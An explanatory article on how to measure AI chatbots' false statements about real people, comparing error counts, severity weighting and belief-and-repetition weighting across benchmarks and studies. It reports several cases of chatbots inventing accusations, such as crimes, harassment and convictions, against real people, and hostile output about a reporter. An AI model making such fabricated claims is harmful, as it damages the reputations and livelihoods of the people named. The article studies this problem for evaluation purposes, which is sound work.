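# Should tests of false AI statements about real people count the errors, or weigh how far they are believed and repeated?

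## How a false statement about a real person leads to harm

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer many questions about people, such as what someone has published or whether they have been in trouble with the law, and some of the answers are wrong. A *false statement about a person* is an untrue factual claim that a model makes about an identifiable person. It is a kind of *hallucination*, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes broadly as plausible but nonfactual content, though some tests define the word more narrowly. False statements about people have already led to lawsuits, and a German court has held Google liable for false answers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results (Bonk, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, 2026).

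Researchers usually measure false AI statements by counting them. They ask a model a set of questions, check the answers and report an *error rate*, which is the share of either claims or answers that are false. Many tests also record *abstention*, where the model declines to answer or outputs that it does not know. These figures don't measure what happens after the model answers, including whether anyone believes or repeats a false statement. People disagree about whether tests should take any of this into account.

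### Why models produce false biographies

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous body of text what text is likely to look like. This makes it very good at producing plausible text. On many subjects, plausible text also tends to be true, but a birthday can easily be plausible and wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's date of birth, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year.

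Kalai and colleagues explain a model's false statements by comparing writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting, if imperfectly, when the statements to which it assigns a high probability are treated as valid. They prove that the share of errors in what a model writes is at least roughly twice the share of statements it would sort wrongly. Misspellings are easy to sort because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have none, so nothing about a date shows whether it is a person's true birthday or one of the 364 false ones.

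The proof implies that, even if its training text contains no errors, a model fresh from pretraining should get facts like these wrong at a rate at least equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, we should expect at least a fifth of the model's birthday statements to be false. Later training can teach a model to abstain, though Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing and so discourage abstaining.

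Little is written about most people. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about thousands of people and products, without web search, and counted a model as recognising someone if its answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that the question had not supplied. The average share of models that recognised a person was 0.98 for recent Nobel laureates in physics, 0.40 for working researchers, and 0.12, or about four models in 36, for gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Li's earlier work found that a common East Asian surname roughly halves recognition. A model that answers "unknown" scores the same zero as one that makes up a career, so these figures are not error rates. But they show how much room there is for error, even with accomplished people who have some public record. A private person presumably has less of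 one. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about things that do not exist, treats it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate when a subject is rarer in the training text.

It is less clear why a model invents an answer instead of declining to give one. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) offers part of an answer for Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. Some patterns of activity inside the models occur almost only with names they have facts about, and others almost only with names they don't. Asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, an unaltered model declined to answer. When the researchers strengthened the "known" pattern, it invented details. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the smaller model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could even refuse a question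 about a famous player. So a model can probably produce a false biography when it registers a name as familiar but has no facts about the person. The experiment created that state artificially, in small models, so it does not show how often the same state causes false biographies in ordinary use.

False statements can also grow out of true facts about a person. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that ChatGPT 3.5 produced a false claim that Mark Lemley, a law professor, had been liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He has written academic articles about trade secrets, and they suspect that the model's "best guess" came from that association.

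### Inventions, mix-ups and distortions

An *invention* is a false statement with no basis in any real event. ChatGPT produced an accusation that the law professor Jonathan Turley had harassed students on a trip to Alaska, and cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article. Krueger and Osler recount in *AI Gossip* (2025) that there was no such trip, accusation or article. Inventions can also be silly. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), Binns and Edwards describe a clickbait site that ran a quotation attributed to Binns on whether an AI-generated Hagrid might replace the actor Robbie Coltrane. Binns did not remember speaking to the site, which also wrongly placed him at Cambridge instead of Oxford. He and Edwards assume that a language model wrote the quotation.

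A *mix-up* attaches true facts to the wrong person. One of the American lawsuits listed by Binns and Edwards arose because an AI system attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert with the same name. Mix-ups are especially hard to handle by counting errors. For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and had models write a biography for each name from retrieved Wikipedia passages. For Dick Hanley, one model combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of an American football figure, as if they were one man. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into single claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. It gave this biography 100 percent because every claim was true of some Dick Hanley. When human annotators checked each claim against the one person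 the text seemed to describe, the model's average score fell from 94.8 to 78.4 percent, below that of another model that had scored lower on FActScore.

Those were 2023 models, but web search has not eliminated the problem. *SearchAuditor* (2026), an analysis of how search-using models fail, includes a case in which Kimi-K2.6 had to identify someone from three biographical clues. The model treated a snippet from a crossword-answer site as proof of identity and named a different real person.

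A *distortion* misstates a true source. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been the whistleblower in a foreign bribery scandal, but ChatGPT's output described him as one of the guilty parties. Cossio makes a related distinction between output that contradicts a text given to the model and output that contradicts its training data or reality. A distortion may cite, or at least name, a real source. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), James Keene's complaint alleges that an AI Overview cited Wikipedia for a life sentence that the article did not mention.

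These kinds overlap (Lemley's case is an invention with some true fact behind it), but the distinction is useful because they differ in how easily a reader could catch them. A reader who looks for the article about Turley finds nothing, which is a warning, but checking the facts about Dick Hanley one at a time gives no warning because each is true.

### From output to harm

Two models each write a biography of a hypothetical accountant who graduated in 2009 and has never faced a criminal charge. Each biography makes ten claims, nine of them correct. The first model wrongly says she graduated in 2011, and the second wrongly says she was convicted of fraud in 2016. Both models have an error rate of 10 percent if the test counts false claims, or 100 percent if it counts answers that contain a false claim.

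False statements that count equally as errors can differ in the harm they lead to. A model first has to produce the statement, and whether it does depends on the model, the name and the language. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes a test in which the developers tried to elicit an invented lawsuit, or a partly wrong biography, about a private person. The model refused most attempts, and its other answers carried disclaimers or did not reasonably point to anyone real, but results varied a lot between languages and names.

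Someone then has to read the statement and believe it. A *reader* is anyone who receives the model's statement, whether from the model or from another person who passes it on. Henderson and colleagues give three reasons why many readers would believe it: stories in this authoritative style are generally true in ordinary life, ChatGPT is right about a great deal, and most people do not understand how it works or that it makes things up. The style is a large part of why people would believe a false report of a crime, which has the features of a real report, including quotations from reputable newspapers.

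*Overreliance* means accepting or acting on a model's output when it is wrong. *Automation bias* is the broader tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. The *belief rate*, written *b*, is the probability that a first reader believes a given false statement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of conversations with chatbots. Of the twelve replies that contained factual claims, nine had at least one error, and most of the errors were plausible. Users did not always notice them, and in two cases preferred the reply with the most mistakes. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate *b*, and the errors were mostly inexact numbers and made-up book titles, which are very different from a false report of a fraud conviction.

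A reader who believes the statement may act on it. If an employer believes the accountant was convicted and doesn't hire her, she is seriously harmed even though only one person read the statement and nobody repeated it. The wrong graduation year is probably easier to believe, since nobody has a reason to doubt it, but hardly anyone would treat her differently because of it. An employer who compared it with her CV and concluded that she had lied would be an exception. The two statements differ in *severity*, which is how damaging a false statement would be to the person if readers believed it.

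The reader may also repeat the statement. *Onward spread* (*r*) is the average number of people each believer convinces by repeating it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 1,000 people read about the conviction, *b* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.2. Then 300 readers believe it and convince 60 more people, who can pass it on in turn. People also judge repeated statements truer than new ones, a finding called the *illusory truth effect*, so repetition may persuade people who have met the claim before.

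Krueger and Osler argue that false and damaging claims spread from chatbots to users and also from one chatbot to another, when one system's output or discussion of it ends up in the next one's training text. They think the second route is more dangerous because machines, unlike human gossips, are not restrained by the need to stay believable. Their main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who published an unflattering account of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Chatbots with no connection to Bing later produced hostile descriptions of him, and Meta's Llama 3 ended one with "I hate Kevin Roose". AI researchers think online discussion of his article had probably entered the training data. Because that explanation is conjecture and much of the output was opinion rather than checkable falsehood, the case is at best suggestive evidence that false factual claims spread from model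 to model.

The harms Krueger and Osler list include lost reputation, lost work, shame, and a soft kind of blacklisting in which employers or landlords quietly pass someone over. The blacklisting may never be discovered. Roose found out about the statements because friends and readers sent him screenshots, whereas the accountant would not hear back about the job.

### Three views of what to score

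One view is that a test should count errors and report what share of a model's claims or answers about people are false, regardless of the consequences. Another is that it should weight each error by severity, so that a false claim of a fraud conviction counts against a model far more than a wrong graduation year. A third is that it should use a *reliance-weighted score*, which weights each false statement by how much people can be expected to believe and repeat it, and usually by severity as well.

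Much of the disagreement is about whether readers believe some falsehoods more than others. If they believed every false statement at the same rate, multiplying each error by *b* would scale all the scores by the same factor and leave the ranking of models unchanged. Measuring belief is worth the extra work only if some models' errors are more believable than others', or if the believable errors are also the damaging ones. Similarly, the value of measuring repetition depends on how harm usually happens. If most of it comes from a single reader in a position of power, such as the employer, *r* adds little, but if most of it comes from rumours, a score without *r* misses most of the damage.

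People who agree that belief and repetition matter may still doubt that anyone can measure them. Counting errors requires a reliable record of the facts. Estimating belief (*b*) also requires readers, who may behave differently in an experiment than at home. Repetition (*r*) depends on what people do with a statement long after they close the chat window.

People also disagree about whether a falsehood that nobody believes still wrongs its subject, a moral question that no measurement would settle. A score based on belief gives such a statement a weight of about zero. Data protection law offers some support for objecting to that. Binns and Edwards explain that in Europe and many other places, people have a right to have data about them corrected on the ground that it is inaccurate. English libel law falls somewhere between the two approaches. Its test is whether the published words tend to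 damage a reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, and anyone who repeats them is in principle as responsible as the original author.

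## The case for counting errors

If a model wrongly says that an accountant graduated in 2011, a tester can check the year with her university. The tester can only estimate how many readers would have believed the error and how many of them would have repeated it, and two competent testers could arrive at very different numbers. If a model's score rests on such estimates, a company with a bad score can dispute them instead of improving the model. It is much harder for the company to dispute a factual error, such as a false statement that the accountant was convicted of fraud.

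Error counts are also easy to reproduce. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has public and private questions. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference between them was 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Experiments on belief are unlikely to be this stable, because their results depend on who the readers are and how much they trust chatbots that year, so a score based on belief could get worse even if the model didn't change.

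Counting is arguably fairer too. A false story about a film star will usually have more readers than the same story about the accountant, and more people will repeat it. A score that weights errors by belief and repetition therefore gives developers more reason to fix errors about stars, who have publicists and lawyers, than errors about accountants, who may never find out. In an error count, everyone in the test has the same weight. (European data protection law has a similar outlook, since its duty of accuracy does not depend on how many people read the data.)

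A false statement that a model never produces can't hurt anyone. People may trust a model more as it improves, and so believe a larger share of the errors that remain, but the belief rate *b* cannot go above 1, which limits the damage. Suppose readers believe 30 of every 100 false statements. If developers cut those 100 to 25, readers will believe fewer falsehoods than before even if they believe all 25. A smaller cut could leave them believing more. If the 100 errors fall to 50 while *b* rises from 0.3 to 0.7, readers will believe 35 falsehoods instead of 30. As long as the remaining errors are no more damaging than the old ones and the number of readers stays the same, a large enough cut in errors helps regardless of how readers behave, and nobody has to run an experiment on readers to know it.

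### How the main tests count

PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test that covers only people, consists of questions and publicly available facts. OpenAI reports how often a model answers its questions correctly and how often it hallucinates. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, could not find any further details about the test. That weakens the claim that anyone can repeat an error count, because outsiders cannot rerun a test they have not seen.

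SimpleQA is a set of factual questions that each have a single right answer. Every response is right, wrong or an abstention. The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions.

FActScore, which checks each claim against Wikipedia and failed on the Dick Hanley mix-up, tests whole biographies instead of short answers. A model could score 100 percent by writing two safe sentences. For private people, the bigger problem is that most have no Wikipedia article, so a tester has nothing to compare the biography with. OpenAI has reported FActScore hallucination rates for GPT-5 and several other models with web browsing turned off, so those rates apply to what the models produce from memory. Someone who uses a chatbot with web search may get different errors.

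AA-Omniscience covers general knowledge, so its results are only indirect evidence about false statements concerning people. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, health, law and software engineering. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each response with the known answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The test's "hallucination rate" is then

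incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

### The same answers, two different rates

Suppose a tester asks a model 20 questions about people. It gets 10 right and 4 wrong, and declines to answer the other 6. The SimpleQA error rate is 4 out of all 20 questions, or 20 percent. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is 4 out of the 10 questions the model did not get right, or 40 percent.

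Now suppose the developers teach the model the six facts it lacked, and change nothing else.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | SimpleQA error rate | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20% | 40% |
| After | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

The model makes the same four false statements about the same four people, but its hallucination rate has risen from 40 to 100 percent. The formula produces this result by design, because Artificial Analysis wants to know how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, and the improved model guesses wrongly every time that happens. The SimpleQA figure is the one to use for counting how many people the model makes false statements about.

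The choice of formula can even change which model looks worse. OpenAI published these PersonQA results in April 2025, for models that it has long since replaced:

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 was right more often than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, which OpenAI's description leaves unclear, o1 gave neither a right answer nor a false one on 37 percent of them, and o3 on only 8 percent. Under the same assumption, the AA-Omniscience formula gives about 30 percent for o1, 75 for o4-mini and 80 for o3, which makes o3 the worst of the three, whereas o4-mini is the worst by OpenAI's measure.

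### The latest figures

When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent on the original questions, down from 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company then replaced the questions, removing those that had become too easy, so later rates are not comparable with these. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates on the new version of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's models have far lower rates, with 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of all.

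The 59 percent is the share of false answers among the questions GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, so it does not mean that most of the model's answers are false. The best models answer about two thirds of the questions correctly. If GPT-6.2 Astra does too, it gives false answers to 59 percent of the remaining third, or roughly 20 of every 100 questions.

For some models the published figures allow a closer estimate, because Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 68 percent right and a net score of 46, so about 22 percent of its answers must be wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which together imply about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Over 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon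 and about 17 more wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but if the same pattern holds for questions about people, the subjects of those 17 wrong answers would be worse off.

### Why models guess, and what it costs to stop them

Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for much of models' tendency to make false statements. Most tests report only accuracy, so declining to answer scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Over thousands of questions, lucky guesses add up, so developers who want high scores have a reason to build models that guess.

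OpenAI's older o4-mini model answered 24 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 52 percent. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini ahead by two points, though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers more than abstentions, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer scores one point, an abstention scores nothing and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which beats abstaining whenever *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Accuracy scoring sets *k* at 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. The AA-Omniscience net score in effect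 sets *k* at 1, so answering beats abstaining when the answer is more likely right than wrong. That threshold may be fine for a trivia question, but a 51 percent chance of being right is a terrible basis for telling an employer that someone has a criminal conviction. For answering to beat abstaining only above 95 percent, *k* would have to be 19.

Choosing *k* means deciding how much worse a false statement is than no answer, and a tester can't look that up in any record. So counting errors still requires some judgement. Its supporters can reply that the judgement is at least a single number, which testers can publish and apply to every model.

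Kalai and colleagues also argue that adding a few hallucination tests will achieve little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Scoring has begun to change. In the October 2026 version of its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 10 percent of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to avoiding hallucination.

A model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds right answers, because it can't tell exactly which of its answers are wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model that attaches 60 percent confidence to every answer, and gets 60 percent of them right, is perfectly *calibrated*, but its confidence is useless for picking out the wrong answers, which takes *discrimination*. The researchers simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25 percent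 of its answers wrong. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it has more confidence in the right one 71 percent of the time. To bring its error rate down to 5 percent by abstaining, it has to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. If it favors the right answer 85 percent of the time, the top of the range they found in earlier research on realistic factual questions, the loss is still about 28 percent, and it becomes negligible only at around 95 percent.

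Some newer results look better than this simulation would suggest. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra has a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. But a newer model may also know more, so its accuracy could hold steady even if it now withholds some right answers.

When a chatbot declines to answer a question about a person, how much the user loses depends partly on the question. An honest user loses very little if it declines to guess whether an accountant has a criminal record, since an employer with a legitimate reason to know can find out properly. The user loses more if the question is about a minister's voting record and the model had the right answer.

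Yona and colleagues would rather have models express their doubts than abstain. They propose to count only confident errors as hallucinations, and to treat a hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider. This seems sensible when the error is about the title of a dissertation. But if a model falsely says that an accountant *may* have been convicted of fraud, the hedge is a poor defence, since an employer choosing between two similar candidates might well act on the claim. A test of false statements about people should probably count hedged accusations, at least in a separate tally.

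### Who the errors are about

A test that gives every person equal weight is only as fair as its choice of people. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for academics. They gave three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight disciplines and asked who wrote them. The error rate for each answer was the share of names, out of all those in the true list and the model's list, that appeared in only one of the two. If Ann and Bob wrote a paper and the model names Ann and Carl, two of the three names (Bob and Carl) appear in only one list, so the error rate is two thirds.

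For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98 percent for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36 percent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, after allowing for field, year, title length and number of authors. Papers with two citations or fewer are common, making up 37 percent of the 1.92 million papers from which the researchers drew their sample.

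The 98 percent figure does not show what a chatbot user would see today, because the models had to list names, could not abstain or search the web, and GPT-4o is an old model. The main measure counts missing authors as well as false ones, although the share of false names alone follows the same trend. The difference between well-known and little-known authors is the more important finding, and an average over all papers would hide it.

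These errors may be avoidable. When the researchers offered GPT-4o four possible author lists for each paper, it picked the right one far more often than chance, even for papers with almost no citations. They conclude that the model usually has the names but fails to retrieve them. They also point out, fairly, that a made-up name is not a claim about whoever happens to bear it, but the real author still loses credit for the paper.

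So a test that treats people equally has to include many obscure people and report their error rate separately. But the more obscure someone is, the less public information there is to check the answers against. In *MonperrusBench*, Martin Monperrus (2026) avoided this problem by testing models on his own life. He is a software researcher who describes himself as not widely known and has no known namesakes. He sent each model the same request, "biography of Martin Monperrus", and marked the false statements himself.

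Thirteen models made no false statements about him. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro four and Grok 4 nine, while gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, made at least ten. They included a wrong birth year, a wrong doctoral supervisor, prizes he never won and a photography hobby he doesn't have. Few outsiders could have caught all of these errors, and Wikipedia would have been little help.

The method has obvious limits. It covers one man, who sent each model a single request, and the requests were spread over almost ten months. He also reports errors per biography, not the share of claims that were false, though the longest biography was eight times the length of the shortest. Some models may have scored zero partly because their biographies contained few claims. Monperrus' count for GPT-4 is also inconsistent, with eight incorrect facts in his text and seven in his table.

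He also tried to automate the marking by giving other models a list of the known falsehoods and asking which appeared in each biography. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, found 88 percent of them and was almost never wrong when it flagged one. This would save a lot of work if thousands of people took the same test, but it only finds errors that a human has already identified, so the subject still has to read the biographies first.

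### What an error rate cannot show

In Monperrus' count, the photography hobby and a false award are one error each, and an invented fraud conviction would have been one too. A tester could weight errors by severity, and OpenAI's measure of "major errors" is a step in that direction, but the result would no longer be a plain error rate.

The form of the questions also affects which errors a test can find. When a question is about a date or a place, a wrong answer is a wrong date or place. SimpleQA has no questions about which crime a person committed. A model could have an error rate near zero on short questions and still invent a scandal when someone asks it for a biography.

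An error rate also contains no information about readers. Two models might get the same score, each making five false statements per 100 answers, even if one model's errors are so odd that most people would laugh at them and the other's are so ordinary that nobody would think to check. This limits the argument that fewer errors mean less harm. If developers cut the rate from 10 percent to 5, the effect on readers depends on how much more they trust the improved model, which a tester cannot measure by only counting errors.

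## The case for weighting errors by how serious they are

A test could count errors but give more weight to serious ones, so that one invented fraud conviction might count as much as a hundred wrong graduation years. The weight depends only on the content of the statement, so the tester doesn't have to run experiments on readers or guess who will repeat it.

Weighting errors by how serious they are avoids some of the problems with measuring belief. The seriousness of an invented conviction doesn't change from year to year, or depend on whether the person is an accountant or a film star. This weighting also suits cases in which a single employer does all the damage, because the harm then depends mostly on what the person is accused of.

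Like weighting by belief, weighting by seriousness can change the ranking of models only if the models differ in how serious their errors are.

### Do equal error rates hide different errors?

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 10,000 questions written by an AI model. The questions covered eight fields, including law, history and finance, at five levels of difficulty. Some of the hardest were meant to make models confidently invent answers. Two other AI models compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. The final score was the average of the two, or the median of three scores if the first two differed by more than a point.

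A correct answer scores 0. A wrong middle name scores 1, a wrong country of origin 2, and an answer built around the wrong person or the wrong law 3. The top score of 4 is for an answer that is largely made up, such as an account of a court case that never happened.

Wang then measured how quickly errors become rarer as they become more serious, using a formula that seismologists apply to earthquakes. If *N* is the number of errors that score *m* or more, then roughly

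log₁₀ *N* = *a* − (tail slope × *m*),

where *a* reflects how many errors the model makes overall. (Wang writes the tail slope as *b*, but it has nothing to do with the belief rate.) With a tail slope of 1, errors that score at least 3 are a tenth as common as errors that score at least 2. The flatter the slope, the larger the share of serious errors.

Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different tail slopes, with 95 percent confidence intervals that did not overlap. Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got 58.6 percent of the questions wrong. DeepSeek's tail slope was 0.66 and Ministral's was 1.12. Each extra point of severity should therefore cut the number of errors to about 22 percent of its previous level for DeepSeek and about 8 percent for Ministral. DeepSeek looks considerably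 more dangerous by this measure, despite having the same error rate.

### What the tail slope gets wrong

The paper also estimates how many errors each model would make in a million questions, and for this pair the numbers tell a different story:

| Score of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

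DeepSeek, supposedly the worse model, made no more serious errors than Ministral. (The last row comes from two errors against three in about 4,000 questions, so it means little by itself.)

The likely reason is that Wang's method estimates each model's slope only from errors above a cutoff, and the cutoff differs between models. On the full set of questions, it was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. When Wang measured Ministral's slope from 0.5, on the smaller set of questions, it was 0.53, which is flatter than DeepSeek's. The choice of cutoff also reverses another of the paper's findings. Larger models tend to have flatter slopes with the method's own cutoffs, but steeper ones with a fixed cutoff of 1.5.

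The AI judges' scores also have problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between individual AI judges was 0.37, and the reliability of two judges' average was 0.55. Three human experts who scored 519 answers agreed much more, at 0.66, and the reliability of their average was 0.85. A human reviewer also checked 340 answers that the AI judges had scored as 2, and thought a third deserved 0 or 0.5.

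The figure of 85 pairs is based on what Wang calls human-consensus scores, which supposedly cover 186,521 answers. The paper doesn't explain how people scored so many. With AI judges alone, only 31 pairs differ. Wang also presents slopes for DeepSeek and Ministral as a human-consensus result, but they match, to the third decimal, the slopes in a table that Wang attributes to the AI judges.

The ranking of models depends on using all nine levels of the scale. When Wang merged them into seven, the new ranking correlated with the original at only 0.43, and with five levels the correlation fell to 0.16. But in a pilot study, a human rater could reliably tell apart only six of the nine. Fewer levels would be easier to apply. Wang reports that Asgari and colleagues used just three in a 2025 paper that also argued for looking beyond the error count. Three levels are probably too few to estimate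 a tail slope, but they may be enough to separate a wrong date from a false conviction.

Wang is an independent researcher working alone. The 21 models include no proprietary systems or reasoning models, so the results don't cover the chatbots that most people use.

Even so, the main idea may be right, and simple counts support it better than the slope does.

On the full set of questions, the error rate was 55.8 percent for Google's small Gemma 3 4B and 55.4 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma made 371 errors that scored 3 or more, while Maverick made only 107 that scored even 2.5 or more. The confidence intervals of their tail slopes overlap, so the slope does not clearly separate the two models. Some of the gap may come from the judging, because the second AI judge often failed to return a score for the smaller models. But among all pairs of models with similar error rates, Wang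 found 58 whose numbers of errors scoring 3 or more differed by more than chance would explain.

A tester who wants to use such counts has to find the serious errors directly, which is hard when they are rare. Wang instead tried to use each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many serious errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only 4 of the 21 models, and they were usually too low.

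### Key facts and risky advice

In *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) weight errors by their importance to the question. They built a test called VITALERRORS from 6,733 queries, changing model answers as little as possible so that each one either left out a key piece of information or got it wrong. Scores on existing measures of factual accuracy barely changed, because those measures give a key fact the same weight as a passing detail. The researchers' own measures, which take account of how relevant and important each claim is to the query, detected the errors and omissions more reliably.

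For false statements about people, an error's relevance to the question is a poor measure of how serious the error is. Suppose a user asks when an accountant graduated, and the model gives the wrong year and falsely adds that she was later convicted of fraud. A measure based on relevance could penalise the wrong year more heavily, because the user asked only about the year.

A biography can mislead by omission even when every claim in it is true. It might report that police arrested an accountant in 2016 but leave out that they had the wrong woman. An error count would miss this, and so would a severity score that covers only false claims.

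In medicine, the danger of an answer depends largely on what a patient might do with it. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scores answers by searching them for risky language, such as instructions to start or stop a treatment, doses, mentions of high-risk drugs, and advice to go to hospital or stay away. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. Advice against seeking care, for example, weighs more than a general expression of urgency. The score is

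(sum of the weights of the risky phrases) ÷ (1 + log(1 + length of the answer)).

Doshi put 200 invented patient questions to three sizes of FLAN-T5, an old family of small Google models. Treatment instructions appeared in 31 percent of the largest model's answers, 2.5 percent of the middle one's and 13.5 percent of the smallest one's.

Doshi makes clear that the score does not depend on whether the advice is wrong. In one question, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours asks whether to wait it out. Telling this patient to go to an emergency room is probably right, but it would still raise the score.

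A similar word list for biographies would flag "convicted" and "fraud" in a true account of a real fraudster, and in the sentence "she was never convicted of fraud". It could still save work by picking out the answers a human should check first. But the test would have to drop the division by length, because an invented conviction is no less damaging in a long biography than in a short one.

### OpenAI's count of major errors

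OpenAI has used a simpler version of severity weighting, with two levels. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an AI grader with web access checked answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and sorted the errors into minor and major. OpenAI then reported the share of claims that were false and the share of answers with at least one major false claim. OpenAI also gave the average number of correct claims per answer:

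| | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A slightly smaller share of claims were false in o3's answers than in GPT-4o's, but slightly more of o3's answers contained a major error. The greater length of o3's answers can explain why the two measures rank the models differently. If the grader marked every claim as either correct or false, an average o3 answer contained about 8.8 claims, 1.12 of them false, and an average GPT-4o answer contained about 7.8, 1.01 of them false. So o3 made 11 percent more false claims per answer, while its share of answers with a major error was only 7 percent higher. This suggests that its false claims were no more serious than GPT-4o's.

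Someone judging the quality of a model's claims should allow for the length of its answers. The accountant has less reason to, because a longer answer about her has more room for a false accusation.

The comparison between o3 and gpt-5-thinking is better evidence that measuring severity adds information. By the same estimate, false claims per answer fell by 70 percent, and answers with a major error fell by 78 percent. Serious errors seem to have fallen somewhat more than the rest, which an error rate alone would not show.

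All of this depends on what counts as a major error, which OpenAI's account of the test does not define. Human reviewers agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time, but they were judging whether claims were true, so their agreement is not evidence that people would distinguish minor from major errors the way the grader does.

The results are also hard to compare over time. Aigazine, a website that covers AI, reported figures from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, released with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The older GPT-5 Thinking had a major error in 7.3 percent of its answers, up from 4.8 percent in August, but only 1.1 percent of its claims were false, down from 4.5 percent. The same model is unlikely to have improved so much on one measure while getting so much worse on the other, so the test had probably changed. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a major error in 5.8 percent of its answers,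 which is lower than the older model's December rate but higher than its August rate.

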